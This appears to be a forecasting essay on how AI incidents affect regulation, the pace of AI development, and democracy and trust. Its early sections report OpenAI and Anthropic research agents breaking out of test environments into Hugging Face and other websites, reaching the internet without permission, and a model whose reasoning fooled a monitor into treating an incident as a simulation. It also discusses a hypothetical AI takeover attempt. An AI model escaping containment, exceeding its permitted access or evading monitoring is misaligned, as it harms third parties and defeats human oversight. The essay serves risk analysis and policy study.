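OpenAI isolated the research model that had led the break-in and paused one stage of training for models it meant to release. It now requires automatic monitoring of the written reasoning of models above a certain capability whenever they use tools during training or testing. If the monitoring system raises its most serious alarm, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI found that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

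These changes delayed training at OpenAI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told a journalist quoted by the blog thezvi that training of the next model, Astra, had stopped for two weeks and that a larger run remained on hold. By 7 September, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI was already rolling out Astra. Anthropic's own changes, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), include more thorough monitoring and requirements that outside partners must meet before testing unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

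US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran presented the AI Kill Switch Act on 22 July. It would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and build the means to suspend their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Such a bill takes time to draft, so the breach probably explains its timing better than its contents. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal expressed alarm at reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures. Representative Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that OpenAI had not answered questions from 10 August, including how often its models had reached the internet without permission.

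*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by Transformer on 4 December, describes three major proposals that came later. Each would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

President Trump's position moved back and forth. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he announced a task force (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). By 19 November he was telling foreign leaders that his government opposed robust regulation of any kind (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

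There were also three international responses. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two governments would hold regular talks and set up a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November. The American treasury secretary said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no written statement of this. The second response, the Paris Call, commits six countries and ten companies to share alerts about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines, and neither the United States nor China signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The third is an appeal by António Guterres, reported in Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls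 for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Response | Binding? | Due to the July disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | US executive order on vetting leading models for up to a month before release | No | No, it came earlier |
| June | US export controls force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models for a time | Yes | No, it came earlier |
| 22 July | AI Kill Switch Act | No, a proposal | Its timing, probably |
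| July to October | OpenAI pauses some training, adds monitoring and cuts off live internet access in tests | Only as company policy | Yes, together with later discoveries |
| 31 August | Anthropic sets out stricter monitoring and rules for test partners | Only as company policy | Partly, since it had found break-ins of its own |
| September | US and China announce talks and an incident channel | No | Unclear |
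| September | Australia sets up a taskforce and reviews its laws | No, though it plans AI safety legislation for 2027 | No, the Medicare breach prompted it |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | It sets no rules for companies | Unclear |
| 9 November | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | No | Unclear |
| November | Trump and Xi discuss "joint guardrails" | No | Unclear |
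| 23 November | UN Secretary-General asks for a global framework within a year | No | Unclear |
| By 4 December | Three major proposals in Congress | No | Partly, at most |

The only government action in the table that bound a company came before the July disclosure. The European Union also requires companies to report serious incidents, but under a law that predates all the break-ins. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to European regulators, and adds that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events.

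The forecast's safest prediction was that the United States or China would introduce a new duty to report AI incidents. Neither country appears to have done so because of the break-ins. It is too early to call the prediction wrong, although governments took only five months after Chernobyl to agree on a treaty requiring notification of nuclear accidents. Late reporting has angered Australian and American officials, and American legislators now have bills they could take up, so the 90% and 85% estimates still look reasonable. A draft law to limit training has made such limits more likely, but the president's opposition to strong regulation has made them less likely. This gives no reason to change the 45% estimate for limits after a takeover attempt.

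The break-ins are also an early test of whether lesser incidents make people much more careful, as Shah expected, or only moderately so, as Kokotajlo did. The Hugging Face breach belongs around the second step of Shah's scale, harm comparable to a crime. OpenAI delayed valuable research because of it, which supports Shah's prediction. But a two-week pause followed by a release looks more like moderate caution, and no government has limited training. The evidence so far fits Kokotajlo's prediction better, although Shah's also covered worse incidents that have not happened.

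### A wake-up call, or a badly locked door

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, called the Hugging Face breach a "wake-up call" and predicted more autonomous cyberattacks if development continued on its present course. Soares called it a warning shot against making AI systems smarter, and thought that heeding it would probably require cooperation with China. In 2022 he had argued that such events would not change much, but he told Ortutay and colleagues that he hoped this one might wake up national security officials. He was not sure it would, and said the next one might instead. OpenAI itself adopted the term "warning shot" in August.

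John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was less alarmed. He pointed out that people have attacked computers for as long as the internet has existed, and that the abilities that let a model break into a system also help defenders. He also noted that the alarm benefited OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, because investors take stories about dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful.

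The law professor Kate Klonick develops this criticism furthest in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026). She accepts that the breach was real and does not think OpenAI staged it, but she objects to the company's description of it as the work of models so capable that they fought their way out. She calls this "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that takes an industry's grandest claims at face value and so helps to promote it. If legislators accept the story, she argues, they will build kill switches for overpowered machines and overlook that a company ran a dangerous test with its safeguards off, harmed a third party and had no outside oversight. Most existing and proposed rules do not cover what AI companies do internally, which is where this breach began. She would require incident reports, independent audits of test environments, security standards for internal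 testing and liability for harm to outsiders.

Klonick also warns that a poor regulatory choice may last. Websites still have cookie notices, though people have known for years that they achieve little, because replacing a regulatory system is much harder than starting one. A small incident could therefore set the long-run form of AI regulation before anyone knows what a large one would require.

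Klonick was writing in July, and the later investigations support both sides. OpenAI admitted that it had not run its usual monitors on the test and had missed signs since May. It also found that the normal ChatGPT setup made its models over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in a similar test. Those findings favour Klonick, but her conclusion that someone had left the door open fits Anthropic's cases better than OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access and got out through previously unknown flaws. Anthropic had left a way out open, but still decided that this did not excuse what its models did once they were out. Closing it would have prevented all four of the Anthropic break-ins, but the models would have been just as reckless.

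The hype explanation also doesn't account well for the pauses, since a company that wanted only to advertise its models would have little reason to delay its largest training run. And the break-ins could be a real warning even if OpenAI exaggerated them. The two camps mostly disagree about what kind of warning they were. Bengio and Soares see an early sign of systems that people may be unable to control, while Klonick sees ordinary corporate carelessness. Both camps could support many of the same measures for now, though they would disagree about limits on making AI more capable. Representative Casar, who wanted to protect people from "absolute disaster", asked for independent testing and compulsory disclosure, much as Klonick did.

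### From small incidents to a large one

The break-ins are most useful as evidence of how quickly people discover such incidents. Hugging Face noticed its intruders before OpenAI did. Independent researchers found other victims, according to *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026). Most of the 19 incidents OpenAI had listed by mid-October dated from May or June, and the company had taken months to discover or disclose them. After a larger disaster, officials would search harder, but they would rely on the same logs, inboxes and contacts, and the AI might be attacking those too. If governments in the takeover example had waited 83 days for an email, the copies might have become impossible to stop.

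The break-ins also suggest which remedies legislators would try first. Reporting rules, outside testing and emergency shutdown powers have already been proposed, and a large disaster would probably turn some of them into law within months. Such laws would be better suited to the grid failure than to the takeover attempt.

Small incidents are much weaker evidence about whether governments would accept limits that require real sacrifices. Forty thousand deaths would change what voters demand and what a president could refuse. No government had to decide whether to accept such limits over leaked test data and hospital statistics, so the lack of binding limits in 2026 does not show that governments would refuse them after a disaster. The friendly talk between Washington and Beijing is equally poor evidence that the two would agree to limits, since neither has yet had to give anything up.

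The break-ins also don't show much about an AI that tries to hide. Investigators reconstructed them largely by reading what the agents wrote while working, including remarks that their actions might be unauthorised. But when Anthropic tested a new monitor on the Mythos 5 case, the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the incident was a simulation. A system that deliberately falsified its record would be harder to catch, and companies find only the incidents that leave traces.

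A long run of small incidents could also make people less ready for a large one, partly because they would lose interest once break-ins were no longer news. But careful people could be misled as well. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that each break-in has a 10% chance of growing into a disaster or a 1% chance. After twenty break-ins without a disaster, the probability of the more worrying view falls from 50% to about 13%. But this calculation assumes that future break-ins will resemble past ones. Twenty harmless break-ins by the models of 2026 provide little evidence about a more capable model that can better judge when to act.

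Repeated incidents can also improve the response to later ones, if companies record near misses in a standard form and investigators trace their causes. OpenAI now has a routine for publishing incidents, and *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first six reports in September. Services Australia will presumably monitor its inbox more closely. The number of reported incidents may rise because companies search more thoroughly, as Anthropic did when it went through its 481 million records, and a fall would be reassuring only if the search had stayed as thorough.

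The danger is greatest when the first signs of a takeover attempt look like another routine test failure. In late May, OpenAI's staff saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, and the tests continued into July. After a few hundred such alerts, all harmless, the engineer in the takeover example might have filed a report and done nothing more.

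## Estimating the effect on the pace of AI development

A disaster that killed tens of thousands of people would disrupt AI companies far more than the Hugging Face breach, which led OpenAI to pause some training for two weeks. Even so, AI development would not necessarily slow down. There are four quite different possibilities:

- a general slowdown, in which the most capable systems improve more slowly everywhere;
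- a pause in one country, while its rivals carry on;
- a shift of work from companies into defence or government projects;
- an acceleration, because governments want better AI to protect themselves or fear that a rival will get it first.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell which of these is happening. If the best researchers moved to a secret military project, there would be fewer public releases and the field would seem to have slowed.

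### A race in which the size of the disaster cancels out

The main reason to doubt that a disaster would slow anyone down is competition. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two governments that are each deciding whether to deploy AGI first. The model has five quantities:

- V is the value of an AGI that does what its makers want.
- I is the cost of deploying it.
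- π is the probability that it does what they want, which rises with the time spent on safety research.
- D is the harm that each government suffers if it does not.
- S is the share of V that goes to the government that did not deploy.

The government that deploys first, the leader, can expect

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I.

The other government, the follower, pays no deployment cost and can expect

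F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The follower suffers the disaster too, so (1 − π)D appears in both formulas. A government prefers to lead when L is greater than F, and in that comparison the disaster cancels out. What remains is

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the AGI is worth 20, deploying it costs 8, and it has an 80% chance of working as intended.

| Harm from a disaster (D) | Leader expects | Follower expects | Advantage of leading |
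|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 − 20 − 8 = −12 | −20 | 8 |
| 300 | 16 − 60 − 8 = −52 | −60 | 8 |

In both rows, each government expects to lose by deploying, but to lose more by letting the other go first. A government with no rival would deploy only if the AGI were worth more than 35 in the first row or 85 in the second, while one with a rival deploys once the AGI is worth more than 10. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". It widens as the potential disaster gets worse, so he expects warning shots to have little effect on the race unless they change what the winner and loser receive.

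### When a warning speeds up the race, and when it slows it

A warning can speed up the race if each government trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. The advantage of leading then grows by D times the difference between the two probabilities of success. If a government gives itself an 80% chance of success and its rival 75%, this adds 5 when D is 100 and 15 when D is 300. In the second case, it would want to deploy first even if the AGI were worth nothing, to stop the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. Both governments can reason this way, though at most one of them can be right. If the copies in the takeover example had belonged to an American company, officials in Beijing might well have blamed American carelessness and sped up their own work.

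But a disaster also gives people evidence about π, an effect Tan leaves out when he discusses warnings. Under his formula, if both governments lowered their estimate from 80% to 50%, the threshold for deploying would rise from 10 to 16. At 30% it would be almost 27, and neither would deploy an AGI worth 20. A failed takeover attempt is strong evidence that safety methods do not work, so it could slow the race even if it changed nothing else.

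The payoffs can also change, for example if the deploying side must post money that it loses if it deploys an unsafe system. In the example, a liability of 40 doubles the threshold to 20. The liability must be twice D, or 200, to make each side wait as long as would be best for both together. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still help. In his formula, the deployer loses the money only if the AI fails, whereas his text says that the deployer forfeits it for deploying without a safety certificate, whatever happens afterwards. If the loss were certain, a liability of 40 would have the same effect as a liability of 200 that is lost only if the AI fails.

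Another way is to share the prize. Guaranteeing the loser a quarter of it also doubles the threshold to 20, and with an equal split neither side gains anything by going first. Liability is easier to impose on companies within one country, since no authority could collect it from both the US and Chinese governments. Sharing looks more realistic between governments, though each would have to believe that the winner would keep its promise.

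### Where the cancellation fails

The result depends on what happens if a government waits. Tan compares leading with following, so somebody always deploys. Suppose instead that if the government waits, the rival deploys with probability q, and otherwise nobody does. In the example, waiting is then better whenever q is below 60%, or below 87% if D rises to 300. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice if the rival is certain to deploy, but otherwise a worse disaster makes waiting more attractive.

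A RAND study that Tan discusses similarly found that mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the study describes governments choosing whether to start a race, whereas the AI race is already under way. His point is a good reason to think q is high, but not that it is 100%.

It is also doubtful that contained disasters would expose both sides equally. Extinction would affect everyone, but a grid failure would mainly harm the countries that installed the software. If the leader would suffer 100 and the follower only 50, the leader expects −12 and the follower −10, so each would rather let the other go first. The prospect of a contained disaster may therefore deter governments more than the prospect of extinction.

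The winner-takes-all assumption becomes more plausible as AI takes over more of its own development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if recent returns to research continued and nothing else slowed it. A modest military lead could then become decisive, which might tempt a rival to attack first. The paper also notes that the spread of technology could preserve the balance of power, and that it is not yet clear whether a shortage of computing power would slow progress. The race model therefore fits a disaster late in the AI transition better than one in 2026.

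### Pausing alone and pausing together

A country that paused alone would not lose its lead immediately. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which the follower starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, but there is less left to copy as the gap closes. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not from measurements of the United States or China. They suggest that one country could pause for several months without losing its lead, especially if it guarded its research well, but that it would lose the lead if it paused for several years.

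If both sides pause, each has to worry that the other is secretly continuing. Gan finds that an agreement can hold as long as the inspections needed to deter cheating cost no more than each side gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a cheat could catch up. After two years, the follower would need less than six months to catch up instead of twelve. In the main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

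This result is more hopeful than Tan's, since it shows that rivals can have good reasons to keep an agreement even without a world government. However, both could also keep racing, which remains a stable outcome in Gan's model too. A disaster might move them from racing to cooperating, but they would have to agree quickly and while there was still something to inspect, as Barnett's account of lost chips and cheaper training also implies.

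### Two technologies after accidents

Most of the fall in American reactor orders came before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the usual example of a disaster that stopped a technology. Utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, 4 in 1975, 2 in 1978 and none from 1979 onwards, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. Orders averaged about three a year over the four years before the accident, so it can have prevented only a few orders a year unless the industry was about to recover.

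The table compares reactors with gene therapy, in which doctors treat a disease by changing a patient's genes. On 17 September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in an American trial after a massive immune reaction to the virus that carried the new gene. The trial counts are worldwide and come from *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide 1989–2004* (Edelstein, Abedi and colleagues, 2004).

| Year relative to the accident | Reactor orders | Reactor orders cancelled | Reactor construction permits | New gene therapy trials |
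|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years before | 3 | 1 | 9 | 51 |
| 2 years before | 4 | 10 | 15 | 79 |
| 1 year before | 2 | 13 | 13 | 64 |
| Year of the accident | 0 | 6 | 2 | 113 |
| 1 year after | 0 | 15 | 0 | 94 |
| 2 years after | 0 | 9 | 0 | 96 |
| 3 years after | 0 | 18 | 0 | 76 |
| 4 years after | 0 | 6 | 0 | 53 |

Construction permits fell more abruptly than orders, but there would soon have been few new projects to permit anyway. Utilities cancelled 37 reactors in the four years before 1979 and 48 in the four years from 1979. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) notes that 40% of all American cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The average time to build a plant had also grown from about seven years in 1970 to twelve around the time of the accident, according to Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. New safety rules after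 the accident raised costs and delayed some plants, but *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* concludes that both trends were already well under way.

Despite this, the number of working reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, because utilities finished many they had ordered years earlier. Similarly, after an AI disaster, companies would probably complete data centres that were already half built, so computing power could keep growing while training was on hold.

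Gene therapy was growing quickly when Gelsinger died, which makes it a better comparison for AI in 2026. American regulators halted his trial in January 2000, and several others stopped too. Regulators still approved an average of 89 trials a year from 2000 to 2002, compared with 85 a year from 1997 to 1999. The steepest fall in approvals came in 2003, after two children in a French trial had developed an illness resembling leukaemia. These counts do not support the claim in one review, *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches*, that Gelsinger's death and later leukaemia cases basically brought the field to a halt.

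The number of new gene therapy trials per year stopped growing. Using a later version of the same database, Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues (2017), in *Gene therapies development*, found that it did not pass its 1999 peak until 2008, and that it reached 163 in 2015. The effect also differed between countries. The number of British trials tripled in 2000, though from a small base, according to Clinica's *GTAC (Gene Therapy Advisory Committee) reports state of UK gene therapy R&D*.

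Nobody knows how much of the nine-year plateau the accidents caused. Investors had another reason to lose interest, because by 2004 gene therapy had produced lasting benefits for only one group of diseases. AI companies already have products that people pay for, and no regulator can halt a training run as easily as the FDA can halt a trial. Both differences suggest that a comparable shock would slow AI less than it slowed gene therapy, but either imagined disaster would be a much larger shock than one patient's death.

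### What a pause buys and what it loses

A pause gives safety researchers time, and what they learn can protect every later model. It also lets chips and ideas accumulate, so development may go faster once it resumes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) quantifies this trade-off using a scenario largely from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this scenario, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to get from automating software engineering to beating the top human experts at virtually everything. Computing power is assumed to double every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research.

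Suppose a company pauses for a year at the start of this period. When it resumes, it has four times as much computing power, and Gan's formula implies that it finishes in about 11 months instead of 18. The pause therefore delays the result by only about five months. If the company spends the pause on safety, it does as much safety research in that year as it normally does in 26 months.

Governments could prevent the company from catching up. After a year's wait, it could develop AI at its originally planned pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. A rule limiting development to that eighth would preserve the full twelve-month delay and free the rest for safety research or customers. The rules governments set for when the pause ends therefore matter about as much as the pause itself.

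The effect of a pause also depends on when it starts. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a year's pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points from the scenario's 75%, because the company would later spend less time with each dangerous model. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise the chance, because the company would have a dangerous model during the pause. This assumes that a given advance in capabilities is no more dangerous when it happens quickly. If sudden jumps are more dangerous, as people who worry about a build-up of unused computing power believe, an early pause could also raise the chance of catastrophe.

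Recent trends give a rough idea of how much progress might build up during a pause. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the computing power used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms have cut the amount needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year. Together, these increase effective computing power more than tenfold a year. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, because investors would buy fewer chips and researchers could run fewer experiments. Algorithmic progress would be harder to slow than growth in computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that only very tight limits on computing power would slow it dramatically.

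### Damage is different from a decision to slow down

An AI disaster might also slow development by destroying chips, power supplies or factories. Under Gan's assumptions, we can compare this slowdown with a pause. The last column shows how dangerous the final model would be, as a percentage of its danger with no safety research.

| What happens at the start | Months until AI beats top experts | Remaining danger at that point |
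|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 21% |
| A year's pause, with research computing moved to safety | 23 | 4% |
| Three-quarters of the chips are destroyed, then growth resumes | 27 | 10% |
| The same, and chip production stops for a year | 36 | 5% |

Destroying chips causes a longer delay than the pause, but each month of delay is less useful because nobody has moved researchers or computing power to safety. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of destroying chips. In Gan's model, safety research depends on its share of computing power rather than the total amount, so it continues at the same rate with a quarter of the chips. In reality, a company short of chips might cut safety work first.

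Slower growth in computing power can cause long delays even if nothing is destroyed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that researchers need computing power to discover better algorithms, so slower growth in computing power also slows algorithmic progress. Under OpenAI's spending forecasts, the projected date at which AI could complete month-long software tasks half the time slipped from 2029 to 2033. That projection leaves out the possibility that AI research speeds itself up, which would bring the date forward.

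Damage would also rarely fall equally on both sides. If it destroyed most of the leader's chips and few of the follower's, the leader would be like a country that had paused alone, except that it could not choose to restart. It might then fear its rival more.

The two imagined disasters would leave most chips intact. In the takeover example, governments shut down the data centres but could switch them on again. In the grid failure, many data centres would lose power for months while factories elsewhere kept making chips. When the new transformers arrived, companies would have more computing power than before and a year of lost sales to make up.

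### Defence as a reason to go faster

A takeover attempt would create urgent demand for AI, because governments would want it to search networks for surviving copies of the AI responsible, repair infected software and watch other AI systems. Some of this would make everyone safer. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could speed up both attack and defence in computer security, and that progress in fields that favour the defender could make relations between states more stable. Defence is harder in biology, because a virus spreads by itself, whereas people must make a vaccine, transport it and give it to each person.

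A model good enough to find the hidden flaws in one country's power network can also attack another's. A rival may not believe that the work is defensive, particularly if it is secret, and may speed up its own, as the Soviet Union did with its atomic bomb project after Hiroshima. Government control could still slow development in some ways, through security checks and less sharing of ideas, and a government that wanted to stop development could do so more directly. But government control would also bring public money and remove the need to please customers. A large defence project begun in response to a disaster would probably speed up development of the most dangerous capabilities, even if ordinary products improved more slowly.

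The estimates below are rough judgements about the main effect two years after each disaster, compared with what would have happened without it. "Slower" and "faster" describe progress in the most capable systems, whoever builds them.

| Main effect | After the takeover attempt | After the grid failure |
|---|---|---|
| Slower in both the United States and China | 25% | 5% |
| Slower in only one of them | 30% | 10% |
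| About as fast, with much more of the work in government or defence | 25% | 10% |
| Faster in at least one and slower in neither | 10% | 10% |
| Little change | 10% | 65% |

After the takeover attempt, AI development would more likely than not slow down in at least one country, because the attempt would cast doubt on safety methods as well as show that failure is harmful. The slowdown would probably be short. Unless the two governments agreed on inspections within about a year, the one that slowed down would see its lead shrink, or its rival's grow, and would come under heavy pressure to return to its earlier pace.

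## Estimating the effect on values and political power

The disaster's effects on citizens' attitudes and on the balance of power within each country would partly determine whether two rival governments could agree on inspections within a year. These effects would also influence decisions that have little to do with the pace of AI development, such as who may own resources in space.

In his August 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill writes that he expects the changes to be bad for democracy and culture. He thinks the world is more democratic today than we should expect if history ran again. He expects the surviving culture to be less impartial and less open-minded about morality, and less cooperative and trusting.

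### What the argument assumes

The argument about democracy assumes that a disaster would end some democracies, that they would be slow to return, and that democracies are more likely than autocracies to bring about a good future. The second assumption matters most for the long run. Suppose a disaster topples ten democracies. If wealth and education tend to produce democracy, eight of the ten might come back within a few generations. If democracy spread mainly because particular countries won particular wars, perhaps only two would.

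Recent history supports MacAskill's view that democracy is fragile. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), which draws on ratings by thousands of country experts, finds that the level of democracy for the average person has fallen to its 1978 level. The world is much richer and better educated than it was then, so wealth and education evidently aren't enough to protect democracy. A disaster would hit many democracies that were already weakening.

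The argument about culture depends on all four traits getting worse, and on the change reaching the people who make the important decisions before it fades. But the traits can change separately, and there is good evidence that one of them often improves.

### Cooperation after war

*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed data from 16 studies of people who had lived through wars. Nearly all the studies compare people who suffered more violence with people from the same society who suffered less. The effects below are in standard deviations, which measure how much people typically differ. An effect of 0.08 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd, and an effect of 0.25 to about the 60th.

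| Measure | Average effect of exposure to violence | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| All measures combined | 0.08 | Yes |
| Community leadership and participation | 0.17 | Marginally |
| Membership of local groups | 0.12 | Marginally |
| Voting | −0.01 | No |
| Trust, in surveys | −0.04 | No |
| Behaviour towards insiders in experimental games | about 0.25 | Yes |
| Behaviour towards outsiders in experimental games | 0.04 | No |

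In one of the studies, eight years after the violence of Sierra Leone's civil war, researchers asked villagers there to divide rewards between themselves and an anonymous partner. People who had directly experienced violence were 23 percentage points less selfish than others when the partner came from their own village, but not when the partner came from a distant one. Another team studied young street footballers in the same country. Those with more exposure to the war were more generous to teammates but not to opponents, and they received more yellow and red cards.

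Bauer and colleagues suggest several explanations. One is that people who have lost their savings depend more on neighbours for help and protection, which makes local friendships more valuable. Another is that human evolution may have favoured people who supported their own group when another group attacked it. Neither explanation implies that people would become kinder to strangers.

Cooperation can rise while impartiality falls. Suppose that before a war someone with $10 to share would give $4 to a neighbour or $3 to a stranger, and that after the war they would give $6 to a neighbour but still $3 to a stranger. The stranger gets no less than before, but the preference for neighbours has tripled from $1 to $3. If neighbours and strangers later compete for the same vaccine or the same seat at a negotiation, the strangers will do worse than they would have before the war. Many of the people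 with most at stake in the long-run future, such as foreigners and future generations, are in the stranger's position. On this evidence, MacAskill is probably wrong to expect less cooperation within groups but right to expect less impartiality.

There is much less evidence about moral open-mindedness. One evolutionary theory predicts that conflict makes people hold more tightly to whatever norms their group already has, including intolerant ones. That would support MacAskill, but the 16 studies did not test this prediction.

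These studies also can't measure a war's effect on a whole society. If a war lowered everyone's trust by the same amount, comparing victims with their neighbours would show no effect.

### Trust after the 1918 influenza

Aassve, Alfani and colleagues, in *Epidemics and Trust*, looked for an effect of the 1918 influenza pandemic on trust across whole countries. Nobody surveyed trust in 1918, so they used a modern survey that asks Americans whether most people can be trusted. Children inherit some of their parents' trust, so the answers should partly reflect how trusting people were in the respondents' ancestral countries when their ancestors left. For 18 countries, the researchers compared descendants of people who emigrated before the pandemic with descendants of those who emigrated after it, and checked whether trust differed more where influenza had killed more people.

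Each additional influenza death per thousand people was associated with a fall in trust of 1.4 percentage points, or 2.2 points in countries that had stayed neutral in the First World War. Aassve and colleagues think this is because newspapers in neutral countries were free of wartime censorship and could report how severe the pandemic was. The method has weaknesses, since the sample covers only 18 countries, emigrants may not be typical, and the researchers had to use birth years to infer when families arrived. But trust had not been falling faster beforehand in the countries that influenza hit hardest.

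The death rate would be 0.4 per thousand if the 40,000 deaths in the takeover example all occurred in a country of 100 million people, or if the grid failure killed ten times as many among a billion. If each death per thousand reduced trust as much as in the 1918 flu, trust would fall by about half a percentage point. But the death toll may be a poor predictor of lost trust. *Trusting Others During a Pandemic* found almost no change in general trust during Covid-19, despite its millions of deaths. Aassve and colleagues attributed the fall in trust after the 1918 flu to the visible failure of institutions and of ordinary social support. Alfani, in Bocconi University's *The Social Effects of the Spanish Flu*, suggested that a strong and successful government response could instead increase solidarity, though he called this highly hypothetical.

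If he is right, the grid failure could damage trust more than the takeover attempt would. Governments would have beaten the rogue copies in nineteen days, but people would spend most of a year watching officials fail to restore their electricity.

### Threat and emergency rule

Wars and epidemics directly affect much of the population, but most people would know of the takeover attempt only from the news, as with most terrorist attacks. Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* combined about 325 studies with more than 400,000 respondents. Terrorism was associated with more hostility to outgroups, more conservative politics and more support for leaders, but all these effects were small. They were larger in studies that surveyed people only once, which can't show whether fear changed people's politics or their politics made them more fearful. Conservatism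 is also different from authoritarianism, the wish for obedience and a strong leader, so this is only indirect evidence that threats make people authoritarian.

Even support for leaders does not reliably rise after a terrorist attack. In *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust*, Naegel, Nivette and Czymara (2024) concluded that much of the European evidence for such a rise came from exceptional cases, such as the *Charlie Hebdo* attack of 2015.

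Leaders may gain power without a large change in public opinion, because the law often gives them extra powers in a crisis. *State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency provisions and that at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version of the study put the figure at 59%.

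Those percentages are relative, so the absolute effect depends on how often democracies erode anyway. In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney counted 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown over about four decades. Assuming sixty democracies, that is very roughly a 2% chance per democracy per year. If emergency rule raised that chance to 3.5%, and thirty democracies stayed under it for two years, about two of them would begin to erode instead of about one.

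Emergencies may not have caused all of the increase, because a leader who already wants to weaken democracy has more reason to declare a state of emergency. The earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), compares a state of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and can also make it worse.

The kind of disaster seems to matter too. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, found that democracy declined after emergencies declared over domestic events that people had caused, but not after those declared over natural disasters. In a study of 170 countries, *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters*, Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024) found that expression was briefly freer and civil society more active after natural disasters. IGCC's *Climate disasters are putting democracies to the test* is less hopeful about severe weather disasters that come close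 together, especially where the state is too weak to respond well. The grid failure resembles a natural disaster because it gives a leader no enemy to pursue, while the takeover attempt is more like a coup.

The main political danger after a failed AI takeover is that the people who defeat it could then destroy democracy themselves. In Turkey, for example, President Erdoğan declared a state of emergency after part of the army tried to overthrow him in July 2016. According to Good Authority, his government jailed more than 40,000 people whom it accused of plotting, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. He also changed the constitution to give the president more power.

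Strong institutions can stop leaders from abusing emergency powers. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, parliament voted it down within hours, and he later lost office. Peltz found less abuse in countries with an independent high court, an opposition able to investigate the government and well-designed emergency rules. In *Pandemic Backsliding*, Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz judged in April 2020 that 47 countries were responding to Covid-19 without endangering democratic standards, but 48 were at high risk. They considered countries more vulnerable if their democracy was already declining.

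By that standard the United States would be vulnerable now, since the V-Dem Institute describes its democracy as declining. Democratic decline there would matter more for the AI transition than decline in several smaller democracies, because several of the leading AI companies are American.

### After the Second World War

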